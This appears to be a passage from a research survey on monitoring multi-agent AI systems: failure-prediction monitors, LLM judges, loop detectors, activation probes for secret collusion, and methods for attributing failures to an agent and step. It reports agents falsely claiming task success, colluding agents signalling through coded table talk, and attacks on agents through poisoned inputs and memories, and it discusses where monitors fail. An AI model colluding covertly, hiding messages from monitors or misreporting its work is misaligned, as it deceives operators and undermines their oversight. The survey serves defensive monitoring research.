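A monitor may also score well by recognising hard tasks rather than failing runs. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent attempted two coding tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every attempt at the harder task a high score, without looking at any run, has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs. Within either task it scores 0.50, because all attempts receive the same score. When the researchers compared attempts at the same task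 by the same agent, monitors reading the early part of a run scored only 0.50 to 0.55, though the signal became stronger later.

Naagarajan and Streif's 660 runs appear to be four attempts at each of 165 tasks. When their monitor scores one attempt, its reference can include successful attempts at the same task, so part of the 0.787 may reflect how easy each task is for the agent.

Operators also have to recalibrate the method when they change the agent or the type of work, but a few tens of good runs were enough in the reported tests.

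### Why a judge misreads a polite hand-over

The LLM judge gave successful runs a slightly higher average probability of failure (0.955) than failed ones (0.937). Suppose a customer asks for a refund that the airline's rules forbid. The agent explains this, changes nothing and passes the case to a human, which is the correct outcome. Another customer is entitled to a refund, but the agent passes that case to a human too. Both transcripts end the same way, although only the second run failed. To tell them apart, a judge needs the correct final state of the database. The judge in this test had the full conversation but neither the task specification nor a way to inspect the database.

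*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found that judges also make the opposite mistake and accept confident but false claims of success. The study covers 9,876 customer-service runs by agents from eight model families. In 36% of the failures, the agent claimed to have completed an action that it had not. Advani used several prompts to test whether five judges could tell these runs from real successes. The best result was an AUROC of 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed.

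Missing information explains only part of this. Giving Sonnet the full task specification raised its AUROC from 0.576 to 0.632. Three judges that Advani examined more closely gave much lower failure scores to runs that ended in confident language than to runs in which the agent admitted failure or handed over the task, regardless of whether the run had actually failed.

Advani also reports that judges scored only 0.54 on a second benchmark, AppWorld. That score is weak evidence of how well they detect failure, because every run in the test had failed. The test compared agents that claimed success with agents that admitted failure, so a judge that correctly recognised every run as a failure would score about 0.5.

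### Newer judges and better evidence

Current frontier judges can do far better when they are given the evidence. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), judges assessed web-agent runs that experts had already labelled. They received the goal, the agent's steps and a text version of the final page. The reported differences between judges imply an AUROC of about 0.93 for Anthropic's Opus model. Better models are probably one reason for the improvement, but the tasks also differed from Advani's, and a final web page often shows whether an action worked.

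The same judge can be more accurate on some types of task than on others. In *AgentRewardBench* (2025), which supplied the expert labels, 94.6% of the runs that GPT-4o accepted as successful on one set of office tasks had actually succeeded, compared with 63.0% on a harder set. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that judges can also accept a failed run because the final screen resembles the right one, because the agent did part of the task, or because they overlook a condition such as "cheapest".

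A judge's instructions and its access to a run's steps also affect how well it detects failures. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted single faults into correct runs of a scripted customer-support agent. Four of the six kinds of fault, such as issuing a refund without checking eligibility, left the final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the kind, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often because the text it read was identical.

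When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all of these faults and none of 100 correct runs. It was much worse at checking the reply itself. Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to some replies. The judge always caught one of the four, but it caught any of the other three in only one of 42 runs. The agent's script and the inserted faults were simple, so real failures may be harder to recognise.

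Some verifiers inspect the application the agent worked in as well as the trace. One of these, *VeriCUA* (2026), wrongly accepted 7.7% of failed runs on a set of phone tasks, while a judge that looked only at the run accepted 15.4%. On desktop tasks, the figures were 13.9% and 27.9%. However, VeriCUA gave no verdict on about a fifth of the runs, and these do not count as wrongly accepted.

People miss silent failures too. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), human annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts after reading an automatic verifier's reasoning. Nearly all of these changes were from success to failure, because the verifier had found a problem they had missed.

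### Loops and unusual routes

Other monitors look for unusual patterns of activity. In *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*, George, Ray and colleagues (2025) built a stock-market assistant in which a supervisor directs a search agent and a stock agent. Because repetition is often legitimate, the researchers looked only for loops in which agents repeat work without making progress.

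Their method counts how often each sequence of calls $S$ appears in a run. If $w(S)$ is that count, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are now the mean and standard deviation of all the counts in the run, it treats $S$ as a possible loop when

$$w(S) > \mu + 0.5\,\sigma.$$

George and colleagues' method first looks for repeated sequences in a run, then checks whether their outputs are nearly the same. The researchers labelled 57 of 1,575 runs as containing a bad loop. The method caught 49 of these and raised about 30 false alarms. Comparing outputs alone gave 267 false alarms, mainly because price histories of different companies looked alike. These results use the best thresholds the researchers found, so performance on new runs might be lower.

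SentinelAgent (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) represents a multi-agent system as a graph, with agents and tools as nodes and messages and tool calls as arrows. It checks each node and arrow, and looks for routes through the graph that match known risks. In an email assistant, a reply that an attacker had hijacked took the same route as a legitimate automatic reply, so SentinelAgent also had to examine the content. The tests used staged attacks in two multi-agent systems. They show that it can recognise particular attacks, but not how often it would catch an ordinary silent failure.

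Naagarajan and Streif reimplemented both ideas for the comparison above. Repeated calls gave a signal in only 27.2% of failed runs and 14.1% of successful ones, because an agent that stops early tends not to loop. Their test of the graph wasn't a full test of SentinelAgent, because there was only one agent and the graph recorded the order of tools rather than messages between agents.

A loop detector can also look better than it is when most runs fail. In *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), 85.9% of the coding runs that a loop detector flagged had failed, only 1.02 times the failure rate among all runs.

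### Classifiers trained on labelled runs

Developers can train a classifier for their own system if they have enough labelled examples. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* did this for a stock-market assistant with three agents and a research and writing assistant with nine. It described each run with 16 features, such as the number of tool calls, the number of tokens and the time taken. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, classified 98.0% of the stock runs and 94.8% of the research runs correctly. SVDD, which learns a boundary around normal runs and needs no examples of failure, reached 96.5% and 89.6%.

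The labels make these results less impressive. A run counted as abnormal if it called any agent or tool more than once, logged an error, or left the route that experts expected. A classifier that counts tool calls therefore comes close to applying the labelling rule, and runs that logged an error don't test whether a monitor can detect silent failures. About a third of the stock runs counted as loops under this rule, whereas George and colleagues found bad loops in fewer than 4% of runs with a similar assistant.

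XGBoost missed only 13 of 438 abnormal stock runs, but these included short runs that took a wrong route without repeating a call or logging an error. Such runs are the closest in this dataset to a truly silent failure.

Advani trained simpler classifiers on the words in customer-service runs. Their AUROC was about 0.83 on tasks outside the training data, well above the best judge's. When Advani trained them on airline runs and tested them on shop runs, or the reverse, the average AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. Adding 100 labelled examples of each outcome from the new setting brought one classifier back to 0.83.

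Another of Advani's comparisons exaggerates the classifier's advantage. When each method flagged 10% of runs, the classifier caught 72% of the false claims of success and the best judge caught 13%. But the reported precision and recall imply that false claims made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs and 45% of the judge's. If 45% of runs contain a false claim, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can catch only 22% of the false claims.

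### What is known about several agents

Most of this evidence, including the main results of Naagarajan and Streif, Advani, Mohammadi and the study of web-agent judges, comes from single agents. Naagarajan and Streif say they have not tested whether their results hold in long multi-agent workflows. The loop detector and the classifiers with 16 features used multi-agent runs, but their labels recorded repetition or unusual routes, not whether the final result was right.

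*Dream2Discern* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test on AFTraj-2K, a multi-agent benchmark that covers maths, coding and tool use. The table gives the AUROC of four LLM judges and of a monitor the researchers trained, alongside results on StepShield, a benchmark of safety incidents.

| Monitor | AFTraj-2K (multi-agent) | StepShield (safety incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.505 | 0.883 |
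| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.709 | 0.956 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.716 | 0.915 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 0.736 | 0.905 |
| Trained monitor (Qwen3-8B) | 0.958 | 0.940 |

The judges did much worse on the multi-agent runs. To catch 95% of the failures, each judge would also have had to flag at least 95% of the good runs, while the trained monitor would have had to flag 32%. But the monitors had to predict the outcome from unfinished runs, which is harder than judging completed ones, so the gap between these scores and the 0.93 for web agents does not show how much of the difficulty comes from having several agents.

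The trained monitor had the advantage of learning from labelled runs in the same collection. Zhang and colleagues repeatedly made small changes to the monitor's weights that made prediction harder, then trained it to predict correctly despite them. Without those changes, the AUROC was still 0.937, so ordinary training on similar runs accounts for most of the monitor's lead over the judges.

In one coding run, a testing agent replaced another agent's correct median function with one that returned the maximum. The trained monitor predicted failure at that step, two steps before the environment reported a failed test. This failure eventually produced an explicit error, so the benchmark does not test silent failures alone.

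There is less evidence on whether monitors transfer to new multi-agent systems. *AgentForesight* (2026) trained another monitor on AFTraj-2K and found that it could locate errors in traces from frameworks it had not seen. But all of those traces came from failed runs, so the test does not show whether the monitor could tell failures from successes.

Methods that compare a run with normal behaviour may face an extra difficulty in teams, because handing off work can be a warning sign in a single agent but is routine among several. In the lecture example from the first section, the booking agent answered exactly the question it received, so its activations and message might both look normal. Comparing the finished programme with the hall's contract would reveal the problem.

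## What do probes of the agents' internal activations detect?

Naagarajan and Streif's monitor measures how far an agent's activations are from those of successful runs, without looking for any particular fault. A probe, by contrast, is a small classifier that learns from labelled activations to detect one property. In multi-agent systems, researchers have mostly used probes to look for secret collusion, in which some agents steer the group towards an outcome that its operator has not approved. The first results were close to perfect, but a study in November 2026 found that these probes mostly recognise agents that have been told to collude, even if the agents refuse.

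### From one agent's activations to a verdict on the group

Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, trained a probe on discussions among four agents, two of which were secretly working together. They recorded each agent's activations at the last token of its public messages, in layers near the middle of the model. They rescaled each of these numbers to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then fitted a logistic regression to separate colluders from honest agents. The regression gives every number a weight. Written as a direction $d$ of length one, the weights turn an agent's rescaled activations $z$ into a single score:

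$$s = d \cdot z.$$

The probe is linear because its score is a weighted sum of the agent's activations. For example, if the probe used only two activations instead of several thousand, with weights of 0.6 and 0.8, an agent with activations of 2 and 1 would score 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. An agent with activations of −1 and 0.5 would score −0.2.

A monitor then has to combine the agents' scores. Suppose four agents score 2.0, 1.6, 0.2 and −0.2. A simple rule takes the highest score, 2.0. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, which gives 1.8. If only one agent stood out, with scores of 2.0, 0.2, 0.0 and −0.2, the highest score would still be 2.0, but the difference would fall to 1.2. The difference is a sensible measure if exactly two of the four agents collude, but an operator would rarely know in advance how many are colluding.

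Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, use a rule that works for any number of colluders. For every possible set of suspects $C$ in a group of $n$ agents, it calculates

$$S(C) = \frac{\bar{s}_C - \bar{s}_{\text{rest}}}{\sqrt{1/|C| + 1/(n-|C|)}},$$

where $\bar{s}_C$ is the suspects' average score and $\bar{s}_{\text{rest}}$ is everyone else's. The set with the highest value gives both the group's score and the names of the suspects. In the first example above, the best value is 1.27 for one suspect, 1.80 for two and 1.27 for three, so the rule names the top two agents.

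### NARCBench

Rose and colleagues' benchmark, NARCBench, first appeared in April 2026. Its core set has 50 scenarios from 17 fields, in which a committee of four agents votes between two options. In one scenario, a hospital committee decides which of two patients should receive a liver. In the collusion version, two members learn privately that the hospital's largest donor favours the patient with the weaker medical case, and they are told to argue for that patient on medical grounds. In the control version, all four agents have honest instructions. The researchers kept 36 of the 50 collusion runs and dropped the rest because the colluders had not coordinated or had not both voted for their assigned option.

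Two further sets test whether a probe trained on committees works in other settings. The "Transfer" set covers six other kinds of work, including code review, stock recommendations and news writing. In the "Stego" set, two blackjack players share information through ordinary table talk, using a code they invented for that game. The table gives the range of AUROC across five ways of combining the agents' activations or scores.

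| Model | Core (committees) | Transfer (other work) | Stego (blackjack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.97–1.00 | 0.73–0.93 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.48–0.88 | 0.99–1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.95–1.00 | 0.58–0.86 | 0.76–1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.91–1.00 | 0.56–0.72 | 0.40–0.99 |

The top of each range is somewhat optimistic, because the best method differed between models and an operator would have to choose one beforehand. The methods also miss many cases on unfamiliar work. With Llama, the best method caught only 38% of collusion in the Transfer set at a false-alarm rate of 1%. When the researchers doubled the Qwen group to eight agents, no method averaged an AUROC above 0.74 on that set.

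In blackjack, where the messages were meant to look innocent, the probe's advantage over an LLM judge was that it needed no examples of this kind of collusion. The judge, running on Claude Sonnet 5, caught 11 of 20 collusion runs after seeing examples from the committee scenarios, which were also used to train the probe. After seeing examples of similar blackjack signalling, it caught all 20 without a false alarm.

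### AcMAS and distance from normal agents

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, take an approach closer to Naagarajan and Streif's. Their method, AcMAS, averages the activations of normal agents and flags any agent whose activations point in a sufficiently different direction. If $h$ is the agent's activations in the model's final layer and $\mu$ is the normal average, the distance is

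$$\delta = 1 - \cos(h, \mu).$$

It is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The researchers set the threshold at 0.12, so a cosine of 0.90 passes and one of 0.85 raises an alarm. They needed only normal runs to build the average, but they used labelled attacks to choose the threshold.

AcMAS had an AUROC between 0.987 and 0.995 on five datasets, in tests where an attacker had compromised agents through misleading text in their input, altered tool results or false facts in memory. An earlier method that analyses the graph of messages scored between 0.91 and 0.94 when the agents worked in synchronised rounds.

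AcMAS also tries to repair a flagged agent by moving its activations back towards the average and regenerating its reply. On common-sense questions, an attack cut the system's accuracy from 98.9% to 16.1%, and the repair restored it to 98.6%. Removing suspected agents, as the earlier method does, raised it to only 78.9%.

But what counts as normal depends on the task. When Xu and colleagues used an average from common-sense questions to monitor agents that call tools, AcMAS flagged every normal agent. The false-alarm rate fell to 7% after they added 300 normal runs from the new setting to the original 100. They report that recalculating the average from scratch needs only 50 to 100 runs.

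### Does a probe detect the instruction or the decision?

In NARCBench, every colluder has an instruction to collude and no honest agent has one. A probe can therefore score well by detecting the instruction, regardless of what the agent decides to do. The compromised agents in the AcMAS tests also had input that normal agents lacked. High scores in these comparisons show that the activations differ, but they don't show which difference the detector uses.

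Mohsin and Rahman reused NARCBench's 50 committee scenarios and added agents that receive the instruction to collude and refuse it. These refusers see the same text as the colluders, plus a sentence saying they have decided not to go along, and then decline in the private channel. The agents ran on Qwen3-14B in groups of three to eight. The main test compared 1,000 attempts at collusion with 1,900 episodes without any.

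A probe trained by the NARCBench method scored 0.46 at separating colluders from refusers, which is no better than guessing. Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt the detection step of AcMAS because its code was not available. Their version flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers, compared with 19% of agents that had no extra instruction. It also flagged 76% of agents that had an honest reason to coordinate in private. These results show that both detectors respond mainly to the extra instruction. Neither detector was trained to detect the agent's decision, so the activations may still encode it.

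The researchers therefore trained a new probe with refusers among the negative examples. It separated colluders from refusers perfectly (AUROC 1.00), but it might have done so by recognising the extra sentence in the refusers' prompt. When the researchers removed the instruction, the extra sentence and the private messages, and recorded the activations again for the same public messages, the AUROC fell to 0.61.

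Part of that drop could instead have occurred because the probe was never trained on colluders' messages without the instruction and handled them badly. The drop was also smaller in three repetitions, where the score fell to 0.75 on code review, 0.77 with Qwen3-32B and 0.80 with Mistral-Small-24B. The instruction therefore seems to account for most, but not all, of the new probe's success.

In some episodes, the colluders received the instruction to collude but never made a private deal or voted for the assigned option. The new probe still flagged 59% of these episodes, compared with 90% of those in which the colluders acted on the instruction. Its alarms therefore depend only partly on behaviour.

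Even the original comparison, between colluders and honest agents, is easy. A simple classifier using only message length, speaking position, number of messages and group size scored 0.883 without access to the model. It scored 0.542 when separating colluders from refusers.

### Scoring before the vote

Results also depend on when the detector is run. If a benchmark counts collusion as successful only when the colluders vote for their assigned option, the vote reveals the label. Mohsin and Rahman found that a rule that only checks for that vote had an AUROC of 0.990 on successful attempts. Before the vote, the rule caught none of them. The LLM judges they tested scored 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it.

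They recommend scoring every attempt before the vote, including failed attempts, which made up 588 of their 1,000. This tests whether a monitor can raise an alarm while there is still time to act. They state that NARCBench scores its core set after the vote. The revised NARCBench paper is inconsistent about this. One appendix places the recordings in the discussion rounds before the vote, and another places them in the voting round itself. In either case, NARCBench uses the vote to decide which collusion runs to keep.

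A reader of the conversation may have little evidence of collusion before the vote, since in 57% of attempts no colluder had publicly argued for the assigned option. Mohsin and Rahman had a language model label which option each message supported, then trained a classifier on those labels. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the classifier caught 5% of all attempts and none of these silent ones, while the new probe caught 86% of all attempts and 77% of the silent ones. Only about one in seven silent attempts succeeded, but an operator would still want to know about them.

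One of the researchers' LLM judges caught 25% of attempts from the public conversation, so the 5% figure is not a ceiling for all text monitors. The researchers treat it as a ceiling for anyone who reads only the public positions. The gap between 25% and 86% is weak evidence that activations reveal hidden plans, because the probe's score partly reflects an instruction that the public conversation does not contain.

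### Evidence beyond the instruction

To look for the decision to collude, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the collusion instruction and told them they could choose whether to follow it. 1,802 agents colluded and 560 refused. Since both groups had the same prompt, a probe trained to separate them could not rely on the instruction. The table compares this "decision probe" with the one trained on instructed colluders and refusers.

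| Test | Probe trained on instructed agents | Decision probe |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that chose to join or refuse, same prompt | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Instructed colluders and refusers, full context | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same agents, without the instruction or private messages | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Agents with a collusive or an honest goal trained into the model | 0.995 | 0.928 |

The 0.98 result shows that the probe can distinguish between agents that made different choices under the same prompt. But agents in a group had usually discussed the choice in private, and their context still included those messages. The probe may partly be detecting an agent's earlier agreement rather than a continuing intention to deceive. That would explain why its worst false alarms came from agents that had agreed in private to coordinate honestly.

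The 0.73 result is better evidence because the context contained neither the instruction nor the private messages. It suggests that something the probe learned from free choices also applies to agents instructed to collude. However, the rest of the context was matched, so the difference between the groups had to come from the public messages they had written. The result therefore does not prove that the activations contained a decision that could not be detected from those messages.

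The last row of the table comes from a test in which no agent was told to collude. The researchers trained one version of the model on replies by colluders and another on replies by honest coordinators, leaving the collusion instruction out of the training text. In a pilot, agents using the first version voted for the wrong option 96% of the time, and agents using the second never did. All the agents had an honest prompt, so the score of 0.995 shows that the probe can respond to something other than an instruction in the context.

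The two probes scored 0.991 and 0.891 even on messages written before any colluder had publicly argued for the wrong option. But training on colluders' replies may have left other traces in the model, such as a writing style, and the probes might be detecting those rather than a goal. The test covered only ten scenarios.

Mohsin and Rahman think the probes mostly detect a collusive goal that the agent holds and has not refused. In an experiment that supports this, they removed the first probe's direction from colluders' activations, and successful collusion fell from 41% to 26%. Removing a random direction did not reduce it. The model therefore seems to use this direction when it colludes. But adding the direction to refusers' activations did not make them collude, so the direction is not enough to produce the decision.

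The decision probe had a high AUROC but was not a good alarm. Its best version caught 45% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. If 10 conversations in 1,000 involved collusion, it would catch four or five of them and raise about ten false alarms. Adding more examples of free choices did not improve it. The other probe flagged every group trained to have the collusive goal, but at the same threshold it also flagged 21% of groups with the honest version.

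A probe that recognises an instruction can still be useful when the operator cannot see the instruction, for example because an attacker has inserted it into a document that an agent reads. In a live test, the probe trained on instructed agents detected 93% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, usually in the round when the instruction arrived. An operator would have to investigate such an alarm, since the agent might be about to refuse the instruction.

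### Collusion that nobody requested

Probes trained on agents instructed to collude may not recognise collusion that develops without instruction. Rose and colleagues tested their probes on pairs of agents that had to review each other's work, but a software bug prevented the agents from exchanging enough text to check it properly. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved work it could not verify. The best of the five methods had an AUROC of 0.728, and three performed at chance level. The researchers caution that some of these approvals may have been poor judgement rather than deliberate collusion.

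Mohsin and Rahman's probe scored 0.50 on episodes released by the group that designed this task. A simple word-based classifier scored 0.89, because the agents in those episodes discussed the collusion openly. Rose and colleagues also imitated the message board from the Hugging Face incident, but only four agents in 1,152 runs posted a solution for others to use, too few to test a detector properly.

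### Can activations reveal a hallucination?

A hallucinating agent usually doesn't intend to mislead anyone, so there is no reason to expect a probe for collusion to flag it. In the clinic example, agent A misread 400 patients as 4,000 and agent B copied the number in good faith. To catch this error, a probe would have to detect that the number was false or that A had no support for it.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that a model's activations mainly reflect whether it is recalling knowledge from its training, rather than whether its answer is true, so probes may not detect hallucinations reliably. Detection worked best on invented answers with little connection to the question. It worked poorly when a wrong answer came from the same recall process as a right one, for example if a model named the city where a famous painter worked instead of the one where she was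 born. These errors were more common on well-known topics. The paper recommends combining activations with outside fact-checking.

Copied errors would probably be as hard to catch with a probe as with repeated sampling. Agent B's activations might look normal, because B is copying the note correctly.

A monitor could instead examine the activations of an agent that checks the message. *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (2025) asks a model to verify a statement, which a person or another model may have written, and uses the model's activations during that check. Because the check relies on what the model learned in training, it suits a claim about photosynthesis better than one about the number of patients at a particular clinic. Xu and colleagues also mention A-Trust, a method that uses the model's attention patterns, which record how strongly it draws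 on each part of its input, to judge messages between agents.

Xu and colleagues' tests with false memories come closest to testing hallucination among several agents. In one published example, an agent's memory contained notes that put Groundhog Day on March 15 instead of February 2. AcMAS scored 0.995 and 0.989 on the two datasets with false memories. But in that example, the compromised agent also had a different prompt, which told it to answer from its notes and convince the others, so the scores may reflect the prompt as well as the false memories. Giving other agents the same prompt with correct notes would separate the two explanations.

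### Who can use a probe?

A probe needs the model's activations, which anyone running an open-weight model can record. In Xu and colleagues' tests, extracting the activations and measuring the distance added about 0.2% to the model's response time. Companies that sell access to closed models can also probe their own systems, but their customers normally receive only the text.

In a system that combines open and closed models, the operator can probe only the agents running on open ones. Each model also needs its own probe or average of normal activations, because the same activation values mean different things in different models. None of the three main studies described here tested its detectors on a closed commercial model.

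*Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) proposes having an open-weight model analyse the text and using that model's activations to detect hallucinations. This could help to check a closed model's claims, but the detector would have no access to the closed model's own activations, so it could not reveal a goal that left no trace in the text.

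## How well can the responsible agent and step be identified?

A monitor or probe can warn a developer that a run went wrong, but to fix the system, the developer also needs to know which agent's work to change and at which step. The usual target is the decisive step, introduced in the first section.

### Defining the decisive step

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) apply the replacement test from the first section to pairs $(i,t)$, where agent $i$ makes a mistake at step $t$. A pair is a decisive error if correcting the mistake, and adjusting the later steps to match, turns the failure into a success. Attribution means finding the earliest decisive error. Only mistakes are candidates. Otherwise, the first step of almost any run would qualify, because a run that is correct from step 1 onwards will succeed.

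Suppose five agents plan a two-night trip with a budget of €500.

| Step | Agent | What the agent does | Would correcting it rescue the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks for a hotel and activities within €500 | No mistake to correct |
| 2 | Hotel agent | Reads "€180 per night" and records €180 for the whole stay | Yes |
| 3 | Activities agent | Lists activities costing €250 | No mistake to correct |
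| 4 | Budget agent | Adds €180 and €250 and gets €450 | No |
| 5 | Checker | Corrects the total to €430 and approves the plan | Yes |

The trip really costs €610, so the plan fails. Someone reading the trace would first notice the wrong sum at step 4, but that mistake is harmless because the checker would have approved the plan even with the right sum. Correcting step 2 would have shown that the trip was over budget, and the agents could have looked for a cheaper hotel. The checker could also have saved the plan at step 5 by comparing the price with the hotel's page. Steps 2 and 5 are therefore both decisive errors, and step 2 is the decisive step because it came first.

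A real run in Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), *LongRCA Bench*, went wrong in much the same way. An agent recorded nightly prices as two-night totals, and a later correction to the food and activities budget left the lodging total unchanged. The agent had listed several properties in one output, at steps 73 to 77. The human label is step 73, but the agents eventually chose the property at step 74. A method that chose step 74 would be scored as wrong, although a developer given that step would find the problem immediately.

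The consequences of a mistake are often easier to notice than the mistake itself, a problem that *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* calls "downstream contamination". In one run, an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and landed on an irrelevant page, and its later attempts to recover also went wrong. A detector that scores each step separately will tend to flag one of those attempts instead of the click.

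### Who&When and three ways to question a judge

Zhang, Yin and colleagues built the first benchmark for this task, Who&When, from 184 failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, each to answer one question, and their runs have at most ten steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and the longest has 130 steps. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the runs. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and discussed those until they agreed.

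The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the responsible agent and step in three ways. It read the whole trace at once, read it step by step and stopped at the first step it judged mistaken, or repeatedly chose which half of the trace contained the mistake. The table shows results averaged over short and long runs, and over tests with and without the correct answer to the task. The last column compares token use on the long runs.

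| Method | Right agent | Right step | Relative token use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace at once | 53.5% | 8.7% | 1 |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% | 5.1 |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% | 2.0 |

The paper's headline figures, 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, come from different methods. Even 14.2% is close to the 11.6% expected from random guessing.

Reading the whole run at once helps the judge identify the responsible agent, because it can compare all the agents' work and see how the run ended. But the judge also has to find one step in a long text, and it often picks a step that is only near the right one. On the long runs, this method came within five steps of the labeled step 43% of the time, compared with 34% for reading step by step.

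A judge that reads step by step can focus on one action at a time, but it must decide before seeing the consequences, and one false alarm ends the search. If it wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, it has a 23% chance of getting past 29 sound steps to reach a mistake at step 30. Binary search has a similar weakness, because the judge cannot return to a half it has discarded. A trace of 128 steps takes seven choices, and a judge that makes each one correctly 80% of the time will find the right step in 21% of runs. In the longest traces, all three methods were almost never right.

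Combining methods helped somewhat. GPT-4o found the right step in 12.3% of the long runs when it first read the whole trace to name an agent and then checked only that agent's steps, compared with 7.9% when it only read step by step. The combined method used almost nine times as many tokens as a single reading.

The results were more useful in aggregate. All three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible for Magentic-One's failures. A developer could use that to decide which agent to improve first, even if many individual verdicts were wrong.

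### What current models can do

Newer models are much better at identifying the responsible agent and step. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted several of them directly on part of Who&When. Claude Opus 5 found the right agent in 66.7% of the short runs and 82.1% of the long ones, and the right step in 50.8% and 35.7%. GPT-5.6 Terra was slightly better at finding the step in the short runs (52.4%), and the older Opus 4.8 was slightly better in the long ones (39.3%). The percentages imply that the test had only 28 long runs, so the two Opus models differ there by a single run.

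Zheng and colleagues also tested whether small open models contain information about the decisive step that they do not give in their answers. They trained a linear probe on a model's activations at the end of each step and selected the step the probe scored highest. With Qwen 7B, the probe found the right step in 47.6% of short runs, while the best prompt found it in 14.3%. The researchers call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap. However, the probe learned from labelled examples in the same benchmark, Who&When, and the prompted model did not, so some of the probe's advantage may come from learning what decisive steps in that benchmark usually look like.

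### Methods that do more than ask a judge

AgenTracer (2025) is a language model fine-tuned to identify the failing step. Its training data includes runs into which its developers inserted faults. These runs are easy to label because the developers know where they put each fault, but inserted faults may differ from the errors agents make on their own.

*StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a much smaller network. A language model first turns each step's text and the agent's identity into lists of numbers. The network then processes the steps forwards and backwards and gives each one an error score, so later events can raise the score of a step that looked reasonable at the time. StepFinder takes 0.61 seconds per short run, compared with 2.92 seconds for the fastest method that relies on a language model's reasoning.

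Other methods reconstruct how information moved between steps. CHIEF (2026) has a language model build a graph of causes and effects, then works backwards from the failure and rules out mistakes that later steps repaired. In the trip example, this should exclude the wrong sum, because the checker corrected it. The result depends on whether the model builds the graph correctly.

SOAP, the method proposed in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, gets a rough version of such a graph from a model's attention patterns. It first gives each step a score $S(s_i)$ for how far its activations depart from patterns common in other failed runs, where most individual steps are sound. It then adds evidence from later steps to get an adjusted score:

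$$S(s_i) + \gamma\,\bar{S}_i.$$

Here $\bar{S}_i$ is the average score of the steps after step $i$, weighted by how strongly each draws on step $i$, and $\gamma$ sets how much this average counts. Suppose the hotel agent's step scores 0.5, the budget agent's 0.3 and the checker's 0.8. The checker has the highest score, although it only passed on the hotel agent's mistake. If the budget agent's step draws on the hotel record with weight 0.5 and the checker's with weight 0.7, the weighted average of their scores is 0.59. With $\gamma = 0.6$, the hotel agent's score rises to 0.86. The checker's stays at 0.8 because no step follows it, so SOAP now picks the hotel agent.

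On the short Who&When runs, this adjustment raised accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6%. SOAP does not need labelled steps to build its reference patterns, but the researchers used some labelled runs to choose its settings.

FAMAS (2025) compares repeated runs of the same task, an idea borrowed from software debugging. Suppose the agents plan the trip ten times and fail six times. If the hotel agent confuses the nightly price with the total in five of the failures and none of the successes, that action is a likely cause. An action that occurs in all ten runs doesn't explain why only some of them failed. The method would therefore not help if the agents made the same mistake every time, and the extra runs cost money.

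The most direct test is to correct a suspected step and see whether the run then succeeds. DoVer (2026) uses such interventions to check hypotheses about what caused a failure. But one successful rerun can be luck. Nearly half of Paliskara and colleagues' failed group orders succeeded when rerun without changes. A developer therefore needs several reruns with the correction and several without it.

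Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SIRCA*, avoid the cost of reruns by having a language model judge hypothetical repairs. They start from a user's complaint, or from a description of the failure if there is none, and build a graph of the steps that may have led to it. In one of their examples, an agent assumes at step 5 that a parameter is 40, reuses the value at step 12 and reports a wrong result at step 20. The user then points out that the configuration says 42. The model proposes repairs, and the software removes the repaired steps from the graph to see which routes to the complaint remain. Each combination of $k$ repairs gets a score:

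$$0.50\,B + 0.35\,\text{Suf} + 0.15\,\text{Min} - 0.03\,(k-1).$$

$B$ measures how much of the connection to the complaint the repair blocks, $\text{Suf}$ how fully the repair would resolve the complaint, and $\text{Min}$ how little of the run it changes. For example, a correction to step 5 that blocks every route, with a sufficiency of 0.9 and a minimality of 0.8, would score 0.935. The final choice also depends on how likely each step is to have introduced the error. SIRCA never tests the repair, so a high score means only that the model predicts it would work.

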